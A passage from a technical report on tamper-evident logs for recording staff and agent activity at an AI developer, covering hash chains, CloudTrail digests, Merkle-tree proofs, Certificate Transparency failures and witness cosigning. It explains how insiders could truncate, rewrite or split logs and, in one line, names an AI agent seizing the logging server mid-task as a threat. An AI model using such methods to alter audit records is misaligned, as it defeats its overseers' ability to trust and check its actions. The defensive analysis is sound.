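The other weakness arises when a verifier checks only the last code, Z<sub>f</sub>. Schneier and Kelsey have the trusted machine do this, on the grounds that Z<sub>f</sub> covers the whole chain. But the intruder can replace record 2, recompute Y<sub>2</sub> and Y<sub>3</sub>, and then write records 4 and 5 with genuine codes, since A<sub>4</sub> and A<sub>5</sub> are available. The last code is then valid, and only Z<sub>2</sub> and Z<sub>3</sub> no longer match. The replacement for record 2 would probably decrypt to gibberish, but a verifier reading other records wouldn't see it. Checking every code solves the problem and requires little computation.

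Details like these are easy to get wrong in working software. Systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, can "seal" its logs with keys that change over time. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023) records a report that an attacker could truncate a sealed log in version 253 and then resume sealing without the integrity check showing an error. That is worse than truncation in Schneier and Kelsey's design, where the log can't continue afterward. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2023-31439* lists a related flaw that let an attacker change past events. The vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability.

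### Who holds the first secret

Whoever has A<sub>0</sub> can compute all the later secrets and forge the entire log. If the trusted machine is in the company's own data center, its administrator is a level 3 insider, and the company's leadership can demand the secret at any time.

To avoid relying on a single trusted machine, Schneier and Kelsey suggest keeping parallel logs with a different trusted machine for each, or splitting A<sub>0</sub> into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can reconstruct it. If the server commits in advance to the number of records, N, the trusted machine can instead compute A<sub>N</sub> and all the encryption keys and then delete A<sub>0</sub>. Someone who later broke into that machine could read the log and write its closing record, but couldn't alter the other records.

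Another approach is to use digital signatures, so that outside verifiers hold nothing they could use to forge a record. Ma and Tsudik describe a scheme in which the private signing key changes after every record, while one public key verifies them all. The server merges each new signature into a single signature for the whole log and erases the previous merged signature. An intruder who removes records from the end of the log then has no valid signature for what remains, so a verifier can detect the removal.

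The fastest version took 5.55 milliseconds per record on a 1.73 GHz laptop. Logging 10 million records a day, or about 116 a second, would occupy about two-thirds of one such processor core. Verifying 10,000 records took 21 seconds, so verifying a day's log would take about six hours. Modern servers would be faster, and a developer could sign batches of records instead of each one, so speed is probably not a serious objection.

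Neither reply removes the need to trust the company's own server. The server must hold A<sub>0</sub>, or the first private key, to begin, and outsiders can't observe whether it erases anything. An administrator who controls the server from the first day can copy the secret before the server destroys it and use the copy to rewrite the log a year later. The administrator could also save old merged signatures and use one to pass off a shortened log as complete.

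Forward integrity assumes that the server was uncompromised for a while before somebody broke in. This assumption fits an outside hacker, an AI agent that gains control of the logging server partway through a task, or an employee who becomes an administrator in March and wants to change a record from February. It doesn't fit an administrator who had access from the start, or the leadership that chose the software. Schneier and Kelsey envisioned combining their scheme with tamper-resistant hardware and periodic inspections, which would make the secret harder to copy.

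The paper also describes a way for several logging servers to check one another. Each server occasionally sends its latest chain value to another, which writes it into its own log. An administrator who rewrote one log would then have to rewrite the others too. This could help a developer with separate administrators for each computing cluster, as long as they don't all report to the person doing the rewriting.

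Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines with poor connections, such as electronic wallets that contact a bank from time to time. They point out that a server with a fast, reliable and secure connection could send each record to the trusted machine as it is made. The illustrative developer's log needs about 19 megabits a second, which an ordinary office connection can carry. The main obstacle for an AI developer is confidentiality, but sending out only the latest hash could avoid much of that problem.

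### CloudTrail's hourly digests

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already runs a signed hash chain for its customers. CloudTrail, its service for logging account activity, delivers log files to a storage bucket that the customer controls. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that, with validation turned on, the service also produces a "digest file" every hour. The digest lists the log files from the past hour with a SHA-256 hash of each, and includes the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with a private key.

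The customer's administrators don't have this key, which makes CloudTrail much stronger than a chain the customer could compute alone. An administrator who edits a log file can calculate its new hash but can't sign a digest that contains it. By default, the digests are in the same bucket as the logs, so the administrator may be able to delete both. But AWS's checking tool starts with the newest digest in the chosen period and works backwards. AWS says the tool reports any time range it can't validate.

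CloudTrail also reduces the problem of truncation. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* says that the service delivers a digest even for an hour in which nothing happened. An auditor can therefore expect 24 digests a day for each region and ask about any missing from the end. Ma and Tsudik considered fixed-rate logging as a defense against truncation but thought it would waste resources, since most systems log events as they occur. Writing one small digest an hour, however, uses few resources.

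A customer's administrator can still interrupt the chain by turning validation off. In an example from AWS, a customer disables validation from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January. No digest will ever cover the log files from those eight days. The new chain begins with a "starting digest" whose links to the previous digest are empty, so anyone who looks for the interruption can see it. An administrator could also break the permissions on the bucket so that digests fail to arrive, and claim it was a mistake. AWS would try to redeliver them once someone repaired the permissions.

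The validation tool checks only log files that a digest lists. If an administrator adds a forged log file to the bucket, the tool ignores it, and a person browsing the bucket might think it is genuine. An auditor should run the tool in its detailed mode and disregard any file missing from the output.

CloudTrail doesn't automatically record what employee 2207 asks an internal model on the developer's own cluster. To give those prompts the same protection, the developer would have to find an outside party to sign digests of its log.

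### The 2026 prototypes

Several recent projects link the records of AI systems in hash chains, but most leave the keys and the storage with the operator. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype, a small Python library, logs training runs, deployments and human approvals in one file. The first record links to the fixed word "GENESIS", and each later record links to the previous record's SHA-256 hash. A verifier recomputes the chain and returns the number of records it checked and the position of the first mismatch.

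The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses a bare hash chain, so a truncated file would pass the check unless the auditor already knew how many records to expect. Their claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail is therefore too strong for the prototype. They mention outside timestamping as an option for stronger protection.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a similar Python library in more detail. Nakrani built a fresh log for each trial, tampered with it in one of four ways and ran the verifier:

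| Kind of tampering | Trials | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a field in a record | 500 | 500 |
| Swap two records | 500 | 500 |
| Delete a record | 500 | 500 |
| Insert a forged record | 500 | 500 |

This is a useful test of the software. If a programming error had left one field out of the hash, for instance, the trials would probably have exposed it. As Nakrani says, though, the result follows from the construction. The simulated attacker changes the log and leaves the later hashes as they were. If the attacker had recomputed them, the verifier would have detected none of the 2,000 changes. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave can't by itself stop someone who controls the storage from doing this. The deletion trials presumably never removed only the final record, since a bare chain can't reveal that.

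Nakrani also found that recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add it to a plain list. At that speed, one processor core can still record about 44,600 events a second, hundreds of times the illustrative developer's rate. Verifying 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

This speed also helps an attacker. At the same rate, an administrator could recompute the chain for a full day of the illustrative log in under four minutes, and for a full year in about 23 hours. Records of 20 kB are probably larger than Nakrani's test events and would take longer to hash, but one person with access to a few servers could still do it.

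*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, chains its records in the same way and has the same limitation. If a privileged user rewrites the whole table, only comparison with a hash stored outside it can reveal the change. Its more original feature is a way to remove sensitive text without breaking the chain. Each record's hash covers a fingerprint of the text rather than the encrypted text, so the operator can erase the text and leave the fingerprint. The system then logs the erasure as a new record. A developer could use this to remove an employee's medical question and still show that a record had been there, which a compliance-mode lock on the full text doesn't allow. Someone who guessed the exact wording of a short question could still confirm it from the fingerprint, unless the system mixed a random value into the text before computing the fingerprint.

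A chain also can't reveal events that the software never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which periodically publishes a summary of its chained log on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's software kept of its own activity. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

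A more informative test of a log of insider activity would give the attacker an administrator's password, the signing keys and a week to prepare. The auditor would get only the altered log and any data that had left the company before the attack.

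## Merkle-tree logs: proving that nothing was removed

An auditor who has saved the latest hash of a chained log can detect any change to earlier records. But to confirm that one old record is still in the chain, the auditor has to recompute every link from that record to the saved hash, which on average means half the log. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the company can prove the record is still there by sending about a kilobyte of data. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted these trees to logs that keep growing and whose operator may be dishonest.

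### A logger that nobody has to trust

In Crosby and Wallach's model, clients create records, a logger stores them, and auditors check the logger. At an AI developer, the clients would be the programs that staff and their agents use to query models and submit jobs. The logger would be the company's logging server, and at least some of the auditors would work for another organization.

Each time a client sends a record, the logger assigns the record the next number and returns a checkpoint, which is a signed summary of the whole log up to that record. The client immediately passes the checkpoint to an auditor, who can demand two kinds of proof from the logger. An inclusion proof shows that a given record is in the log summarized by a checkpoint. A consistency proof shows that the logger only added records between an earlier checkpoint and a later one.

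Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger, which holds its own signing key, may be malicious from its first day. They trust a client only while it is submitting a record, because the person using the client may later regret the record and help the logger remove it. The client therefore has to pass on the checkpoint at once. Their design also requires at least one honest auditor.

Forward integrity gives no protection against an administrator who copied the first secret on day one. In Crosby and Wallach's model, by contrast, the company has no secret that would let it rewrite the past. Someone with the signing key can sign a false checkpoint, but can't make it agree with one that an auditor already has. The log can therefore reveal tampering even by the company's whole leadership (level 4), for every record that an outsider's checkpoint covers.

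The model's designers acknowledge that a client can still log nonsense. Trusting clients is also a large assumption at an AI developer, because the leadership can replace the client software as easily as it can replace the logger.

### Eight records in a tree

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give an exact definition of a tree that is essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's. (The document specifies version 2 of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates.) The hash of a single record, called a leaf, is

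leaf = H(0, record)

For a list of n records, let k be the largest power of two smaller than n. The software splits the list after record k, finds the hash of each part by the same rule, and combines them:

hash of n records = H(1, hash of the first k, hash of the rest)

The logger puts a 0 before each record and a 1 before each pair of hashes when hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as the text of a record. The hash at the top, which covers every record, is called the root. A checkpoint contains the root, the number of records and the logger's signature.

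This example uses a toy hash to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A leaf's hash is the record multiplied by 3. Two hashes are combined by multiplying the left one by 7 and adding the right one. In both cases, only the last three digits are kept. The first five records below are the ones from the toy hash chain.

| Level | Values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 120, 45, 412, 88, 254, 301, 67, 530 |
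| Leaves | 360, 135, 236, 264, 762, 903, 201, 590 |
| Pairs | 655 (records 1–2), 916 (3–4), 237 (5–6), 997 (7–8) |
| Fours | 501 (records 1–4), 656 (5–8) |
| Root | 163 |

The hash for records 3 and 4, for example, is 7 × 236 + 264 = 1,916, which leaves 916.

### An inclusion proof for record 3

Suppose an auditor has the checkpoint for eight records, with root 163, and wants to know whether record 3 is still 412. The company sends the record and three hashes: 264 (the leaf of record 4), 655 (records 1–2) and 656 (records 5–8). The auditor then works up the tree:

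1. The leaf of record 3 is 3 × 412 = 1,236, which leaves 236.
2. Combining it with the leaf of record 4 gives 7 × 236 + 264 = 1,916, which leaves 916.
3. Adding records 1–2 on the left gives 7 × 655 + 916 = 5,501, which leaves 501.
4. Adding records 5–8 on the right gives 7 × 501 + 656 = 4,163, which leaves 163.

The result matches the checkpoint, so record 3 is in the log with the value 412. The auditor has seen none of the other seven records. If the company had changed record 3 to 419 and sent the same three hashes, the auditor would have computed 192 instead of 163.

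### A consistency proof from six records to eight

An inclusion proof covers only one checkpoint, so it doesn't show that today's log still contains every record from last week's. Suppose the auditor also saved a checkpoint when the log had six records. Its root was 7 × 501 + 237 = 3,744, which leaves 744.

To show that the new log extends the old one, the company sends the hashes 501 (records 1–4), 237 (records 5–6) and 997 (records 7–8). The auditor combines 501 and 237 to get the old root, 744, then combines 237 and 997 to get 656, and 501 and 656 to get the new root, 163. Both roots match the checkpoints. Hashes 501 and 237 went into both calculations, so both logs must begin with the same six records.

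Now suppose the company removes record 3 after the auditor has saved 744. The later records move up one place, a new record with value 190 arrives, and the log again has eight records. The company rebuilds the tree and signs a checkpoint with the new root, 719. The new log's hashes for records 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8 are 195, 522 and 700, and the company has to choose what to send:

| Hashes sent | Old root (should be 744) | New root (should be 719) |
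|---|---|---|
| 195, 522, 700, from the rebuilt tree | 887 | 719 |
| 501, 237, 700, with the original hashes for the first six records | 744 | 866 |

Each choice satisfies one checkpoint and fails the other. With a three-digit toy hash, the company could search for numbers that satisfy both, but with SHA-256 it would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible. Removing even one record makes the proof fail, whatever the size of the log.

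Dowling, Günther and colleagues proved in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* that cheating on either kind of proof requires such a collision. Crosby's earlier proofs had assumed that the logger computed every root from a real list of records, which is hard to justify if the logger is the adversary. Dowling and colleagues dropped that assumption. They also proved that a dishonest auditor can't frame an honest logger for leaving out a record it had promised to include, as long as nobody can forge the logger's signature. This should reassure a company that is nervous about giving outsiders the means to accuse it.

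A record is protected only once a checkpoint covering it has left the company. Crosby and Wallach's logger issues a checkpoint for every record. If the illustrative developer sent one every hour, an insider could edit up to about 418,000 recent records without any outsider being able to notice. Sending one every minute would reduce that number to about 7,000.

### What the proofs cost

Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and fed it 80 million system events, about as many records as the illustrative developer produces in eight days. They got these by replaying four million events from their department's servers 20 times. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 KB. With a hash chain, the logger would have had to send 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB.

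On one core of a 2.4 GHz processor, the prototype added 1,750 events a second and signed a checkpoint for each. Signing took 83% of the processing time, and moving it to other machines would have raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. The illustrative developer generates 116 records a second, about a fifteenth of the 1,750 that the prototype handled on hardware that is now almost two decades old.

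Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so 32 levels are enough for 4.29 billion. An inclusion proof for any record in the developer's yearly log of 3.65 billion needs at most 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,024 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most 33 hashes. Checking one random record in a hash chain of the same length would require about 58 GB of hashes on average.

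The tree also adds about 0.3% to the storage needed for the 73 TB of records, because it contains nearly two hashes, or about 64 bytes, for each 20 kB record.

### A log that nobody examines

Crosby and Wallach's central claim is that "tamper-evidence requires auditing". Suppose an employee's software submits a query and receives a properly signed checkpoint, but nobody compares that checkpoint with a later one. The company can rebuild the log from the point just before the query, leave the query out, and sign new checkpoints for the altered version. The old checkpoint would prove the fraud, but only if someone compared it with a new one. They conclude that every checkpoint must have some chance of being audited, and that the logger must not know which ones will be skipped.

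Comparing checkpoints doesn't reveal every deletion or edit. If an insider removes record 3 and rebuilds the tree, the next consistency proof fails. But if the insider erases only the text of record 3 and leaves its hash, 236, in place, the company can still produce every consistency proof correctly, because those proofs use only hashes. Nobody would discover the missing text until somebody asked for record 3. Consistency proofs would also miss an edit to the text that left the hash unchanged. Trillian's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents Google's older log software, warns that a reader who fetches such a record without asking for an inclusion proof wouldn't notice the change.

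Something like this happened by accident to a public certificate log. According to the incident report *Oak 2022*, the log began returning incorrect data for record 135,227,797 in December 2021, while staff were repairing its database. The next entry in the report's timeline is from 22 March 2022, when somebody emailed the public mailing list.

#### Checking records at random

An auditor who can't read everything can ask for randomly chosen records, each with an inclusion proof. If a fraction f of the records is missing, one random check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a record that is still there. The chance that k independent checks all do so is (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one missing record is

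1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If 0.1% of the records are missing, 4,603 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one, because 0.999<sup>4,603</sup> is just under 0.01. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the log. The auditor would receive about 97 MB of records and proofs. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could produce only 32 proofs a second for events scattered across a disk, so it would take less than three minutes to produce these.

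| Records missing from a year's log | Fraction missing | Random checks for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5 million | 1% | 459 |
| 3.65 million | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 36,500 | 0.001% | About 460,500 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.65 billion | About 3.61 billion different records |

Sampling works well against a careless or wholesale purge, such as deleting a month of one team's queries. But the insiders this kind of log is meant to catch are more likely to erase one conversation than 3.65 million, and sampling is almost useless for detecting a single erased record. The 4,603 checks would have about a 1 in 793,000 chance of finding it, and repeating them every day for a year would raise that only to about 1 in 2,200.

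#### What catches a single deletion

If the insider rebuilt the tree, the next consistency proof is certain to reveal the deletion. If the insider erased only the text, the deletion will come to light only when someone asks for that record, as an investigator might while following a job number or an employee's session. The company would then have to admit that record 48,213,907 existed and that it can't produce the text. If a copy turned up later, for instance on the employee's laptop, its hash would show whether it was the missing record.

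The auditor could also check all the records in a small, risky category instead of sampling the whole log. If staff made 1,000 queries a day to models without safety filters, the auditor could request them all. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the company's list of these queries is complete, which Merkle aggregation (described below) can provide.

The most thorough check is a full audit, in which the auditor's software reads every record and recomputes the root. This finds any missing or altered text. For the illustrative developer, the software would have to read 200 GB a day, which one ordinary server can easily handle, but the company might not want an outsider's software to read everything its staff type.

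A full audit also has to read records as fast as the log adds them. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan reported being able to read only about 70 entries a second from a public certificate log, when monitoring it required about 120. The backlog had reached 100 million entries. At about 70 records a second, an auditor of the illustrative developer would fall behind by about four million records a day. A company that wanted to hinder its auditor could limit the download speed and blame server load, so an audit agreement should set a minimum.

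### Deleting old records by an agreed rule

An AI developer can't keep every record forever, so auditors need a way to tell permitted deletions from unauthorized ones. Crosby and Wallach address this with Merkle aggregation, which adds labels to the tree and includes them in the hashes.

Suppose each of the eight records is labeled with the last year in which the company must keep it. Record 3 came from a model without safety filters, so it is labeled 2033, and the other seven are labeled 2027. Each combined hash gets the later of the two labels below it. The hashes for records 1–2 and 5–8 are therefore labeled 2027, and those for records 3–4 and 1–4 are labeled 2033.

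In January 2028 the company deletes everything except record 3. It keeps a stub, with a hash and a label, for each part of the tree it has removed: record 4, records 1–2 and records 5–8. These are the same three parts as in the inclusion proof above. An auditor recomputes the root from record 3 and the stubs, and checks that no stub has a label later than 2027. If the company had also deleted record 3, it would have to show a stub for records 3–4 with the label 2033, and changing that label to 2027 would change the root.

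In a test on four million events, Crosby and Wallach kept only those from one server. Deleting the other 98% took 14 seconds and shrank the tree to 2.3% of its original size.

The labels also let the company prove that a list of records is complete. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) calls it impractical to prove that something is not in an ordinary Merkle-tree log, because the auditor would have to read the whole log. But if each record is labeled "yes" when safety filters were off and "no" when they were on, each combined hash can be labeled "yes" when either part below it is labeled "yes". The company can then skip every part labeled "no" and still prove that it has shown the auditor all the "yes" records.

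Agreed deletion has several weaknesses:

- **Wrong labels.** If employee 2207's agent could label its own query for early deletion, the company could later delete the query with a perfectly valid proof. The logging software should therefore compute labels from the record by a fixed rule, and auditors should check a sample of them while the text still exists.
- **A fixed set of labels.** The company has to choose the labels when the log starts. Someone who thinks of a new category two years later can't search for it this way.
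- **Lost checkpoints.** After the company replaces records 5–8 with one stub, it no longer has the separate hash for records 5–6, which it needs to prove anything about the six-record checkpoint. Auditors must connect their old checkpoints to a later one before the deletion.

The method also saves no space if the records are in write-once storage.

A simpler approach is to start a new log for each period and delete old logs whole. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates, does this with its public logs. McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its logs for certificates expiring in 2025. An AI developer could similarly keep one log per quarter for routine queries and another, longer-lived log for risky ones. The tree would not need labels inside it, but keeping one record longer than the rest of its log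 would require copying it out before the log was deleted.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest use of Merkle-tree logs is on the web. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine site, and hundreds of organizations can issue one for any address. In July 2011 an intruder obtained a certificate for google.com from DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer. Dowling and colleagues recount that attackers may have used it for weeks before 28 August, when large-scale interception of traffic from users in Iran was first noticed.

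Certificate Transparency makes false certificates visible but doesn't prevent them. Issuers submit certificates to public logs, which return a signed receipt for each certificate they accept. Major browsers reject certificates that lack enough receipts. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. In September 2015, Google employees found unrequested certificates for two Google subdomains within three days of their issue.

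This is good evidence that the data structure works at scale, but weaker evidence that auditing would work at an AI developer. Anyone may read a certificate log, many independent organizations do, and a site's owner can recognize a false entry. A log of staff queries would perhaps have a handful of outside checkers, and none of them would know which queries to expect.

#### From databases to tiles

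The first generation of certificate logs stored their trees in databases. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt stopped doing this. Its yearly cloud bill for the logs was approaching seven figures, each log took up between 7 and 10 terabytes, and people trying to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it.

Let's Encrypt moved to Static CT, a newer log design that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023. Static CT stores the tree as plain files called tiles, each containing 256 hashes or 256 certificates. A server can send these files without computing anything, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, wrote for the Chrome team that Chrome had accepted such logs from three operators within nine months. By then, Chrome was considering dropping its requirement that every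 certificate also appear in an older type of log.

Tiles suit an insider log particularly well because a full tile never changes. The illustrative developer would fill about 39,000 bottom-level tiles of hashes a day, each 8 KB, and could put each one under a retention lock as soon as it was full. The locks would make the tree hard to destroy, and checkpoints held outside the developer would reveal any attempt to replace it.

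The software is free and fast. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* describes a general-purpose library for tile-based logs that can add more than 10,000 entries a second on an ordinary file system. Existing certificate logs receive about 300 certificates a second, according to Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*. Valsorda added a log to a small key-lookup service by changing 250 lines of code. Connecting every internal model and cluster at an AI developer would take far more work, but the tree itself would probably be a small part of it.

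#### Receipts that were only promises

Older certificate logs return a receipt immediately and promise to add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025. In six of them, the operator issued a receipt for a certificate that never entered the log. In five others, the operator added certificates late.

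*Running production-grade logs safely with Tessera* (Boneff and Ng, 2025) advises designers of new systems not to use such promises. Static CT logs wait until the certificate is in the tree before they return a receipt, which takes slightly longer. An AI developer's log should do the same, because a 24-hour promise would give an insider a day to drop a record before any checkpoint covered it, and the missing record would look like one of the ordinary failures that Ayer lists.

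### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

Andrew Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a service that monitors certificate logs by downloading their entries and recomputing the roots. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes an alarm that Cert Spotter raised on 30 June 2021. The root it computed from the first 65,569,149 entries in a log called Yeti 2022 didn't match the root the operator had signed.

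Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. The operator reported that one bit had changed before it signed the checkpoint. Ayer tested this by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn, and found that flipping one bit in the first byte produced the hash in the tree. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray, a particle from space that can disturb a memory chip.

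The operator couldn't repair the log, because it would have had to either find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which is infeasible, or withdraw a checkpoint that outsiders already held. The operator stopped accepting new entries, and browsers prepared to stop relying on the log.

The alarm would have been the same if somebody had replaced the certificate to hide a fraud. Only Ayer's further work pointed to an accident. A different certificate would have changed about half of the hash's 256 bits, and nobody could design a certificate that changed exactly one bit. This doesn't rule out malice, because an administrator who wanted to make one record unprovable could flip a bit in its hash just before the server signed the checkpoint, then blame the hardware.

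A failed consistency proof can be just as ambiguous. Ayer (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that in February 2017 the security company Venafi signed checkpoints for 90,161 and 90,167 certificates and couldn't prove they were consistent. Venafi said that an Amazon outage had interrupted its backups, and that its server had restored an old copy and served the wrong checkpoint for about two minutes. An insider who wanted to remove the newest records could deliberately restore an old backup and give the same explanation.

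The people who oversaw the logs disagreed about whether to disqualify Venafi's log. Ben Laurie of Google argued against it if the company could show that every certificate was still there. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, replied that a malicious operator could have issued a receipt between the two checkpoints and then dropped the certificate, and no outsider would know unless the receipt turned up. Ayer wanted automatic disqualification whenever a log signs inconsistent checkpoints, because software can enforce that rule without anyone having to judge the operator's explanation.

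Of the 23 failures in Ayer's later count, one resulted from a security compromise and two from cosmic rays. Most of the others came from poor storage design, delayed additions or configuration mistakes. An alarm from a well-run log is therefore more likely to result from an accident than an attack. But the count probably understates the risk of tampering at an AI developer, since the operators of certificate logs usually have little to gain from altering them.

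Web users didn't notice the loss of Yeti 2022, because browsers already required each certificate to have receipts from several logs. An AI developer with a single log would have no such backup, so it would have to either discard the evidence or accept an exception supported only by its own word. If it sent every record to two logs with different administrators, an auditor could compare the disputed record in both. The company should also agree with its auditors that any mismatch triggers an outside investigation, before anyone knows whose record is involved.

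## Witnesses and copies held outside the company

Consistency proofs show an auditor that a log has only grown since the auditor last checked it, but not that other auditors are checking the same log. A company that holds the signing key can keep two versions, sign checkpoints for both, and from then on only append to each one.

### Two valid histories

Suppose the company shows auditor A the eight example records from the Merkle tree but, from the start, shows auditor B the version without record 3.

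| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 120, 45, 412, 88, 254, 301, 67, 530 | 120, 45, 88, 254, 301, 67, 530, 190 |
| Root at six records | 744 | 887 |
| Root at eight records | 163 | 719 |

All of B's checks pass. The signatures are genuine, every record B asks for has an inclusion proof, and the company can prove to B that 719 extends 887, just as it can prove to A that 163 extends 744. Cryptographers call showing different logs to different parties a split view. At an AI developer, the leadership might give the outside auditors the shorter log and connect the staff's software to the full one, so that a suspicious researcher who looks up a query will find it.

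A and B discover the fraud as soon as they compare checkpoints, because the same key has signed two different roots for a log of the same length. If their checkpoints are for logs of different lengths, they can ask the company for a consistency proof between the two, which it can't produce.

### Gossip between auditors

Researchers call this exchange of checkpoints gossip. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter) described three ways to do it for web certificates, but the draft has expired and gossip was never widely adopted. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this is because the proposals required big changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many parties, or a blockchain. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) points out that browsers also have no standard way to contact one another.

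An AI developer's log would have only a handful of known outside checkers, so gossip would be much easier. The checkers could email each other their newest checkpoints every evening.

Treitz used an automated proof tool to work out what gossip can establish when a log's operator is dishonest. An honest party that collects other people's checkpoints can correctly blame the operator for showing people different versions of the log. It can't tell what the operator hid, because a checkpoint contains no records. Auditors of an insider log would know that the company had forked it, but not whose query led it to do so. If two auditors with different versions also had the hashes in their trees, they could compare them from the root down and find the first record that differs. This would take about 32 steps for a year of the illustrative developer's log.

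Gossip detects a split view only after it has happened, and only if the auditors remember to compare their views of the log. An auditor working in a sealed room at the company's offices, with no outside connection, can't make that comparison.

### How a witness countersigns

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed having outside parties sign each statement before anyone relies on it. For a log, these parties are called witnesses. A witness signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one that witness signed. The signatures are attached to the checkpoint, so the auditor in the sealed room can verify them without contacting anyone.

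*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification for such services, sets out the exchange between a log and a witness:

1. The log signs a new checkpoint and sends it to the witness, together with the length of the last checkpoint that the witness signed and a consistency proof of at most 63 hashes.
2. The witness looks up the log's name in its own list and checks the log's signature. It rejects unknown logs and unknown keys.
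3. It compares the stated old length with its own records. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the length it has on file.
4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, it checks that the root is unchanged.
5. It saves the new checkpoint. The software must do this and the check in step 3 as a single operation, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise move the witness back to a shorter log.
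6. It returns its own signature, with the time.

Suppose the witness last signed the toy log at six records, with root 744, and the company now wants a signature on the version without record 3. The company can't make a consistency proof from 744 to 719, so step 4 fails. If it pretends the witness has never seen this log and gives the old length as zero, step 3 fails. Truncating the log fails too, because the witness won't sign a checkpoint for five records after signing one for six.

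*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a witness's ordinary timestamped signature to mean that the signed version of the log was the largest consistent one the witness had seen at the stated time. The time matters because a company could otherwise hide its newest records by giving an auditor an old checkpoint with valid signatures. An auditor who expects a new checkpoint every minute should reject one from yesterday. The witness specification still lists the general problem of auditors receiving stale checkpoints as unfinished work.

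Witnesses never see the records, so they can't notice a false one. But they learn the log's length, and if new records suddenly jumped from 7,000 a minute to 20,000, a competitor might infer that something important was under way. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, suggests padding the log with dummy entries where the count is sensitive. The paper is an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. Its design closely fits an AI developer's situation because the log stays private and only signed checkpoints leave the company.

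Mih is stricter than the witness specification in two useful ways. The specification makes it optional for a witness to keep a record of a request that failed the consistency check. Mih wants witnesses to treat the failure as evidence that somebody changed the log, never as an error to retry. The specification also lets a witness keep only the latest checkpoint, but Mih recommends keeping them all. Meiklejohn and colleagues put the size of a checkpoint at 112 bytes. At that size, a year of checkpoints made every minute would take up 59 MB, or about 1.3 GB with the larger quantum-resistant signatures now recommended for new witnesses, so there is little reason to discard them.

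### How many witnesses must sign

One honest witness can prevent a split view if everyone requires its signature. But then nobody can rely on a new checkpoint while that witness is offline, and the company needs to persuade only one organization to collude. With several witnesses, the auditors need a rule for how many must sign.

Let n be the number of witnesses and f the number who are dishonest. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting histories, while a dishonest witness may sign both. The two histories together can therefore collect at most

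(n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures.

If auditors require k signatures on every checkpoint, a split view needs 2k of them. It is impossible if 2k is greater than n + f, or

k > (n + f) / 2.

With seven witnesses, two of them dishonest, the number of required signatures, k, must be greater than 4.5, so auditors should require five. If they accepted four, two honest witnesses could sign one history and the other three a different one. The two dishonest witnesses could then sign both, giving one history four signatures and the other five, enough for auditors to accept either. Meiklejohn and colleagues proved an equivalent rule, which also gives five of seven.

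If staff software accepts a checkpoint with j signatures and auditors require k, then by the same arithmetic j + k must be greater than n + f.

#### The cost in availability

The log can still get its five signatures when two of the seven witnesses are offline. But if two dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, all five honest witnesses must be online at once. The table gives the chance that a checkpoint fails to collect five signatures on the first attempt, assuming independent outages.

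| Share of the time each witness is online | All seven willing to sign | Two refuse to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| 85% | 7.4% | 55.6% |

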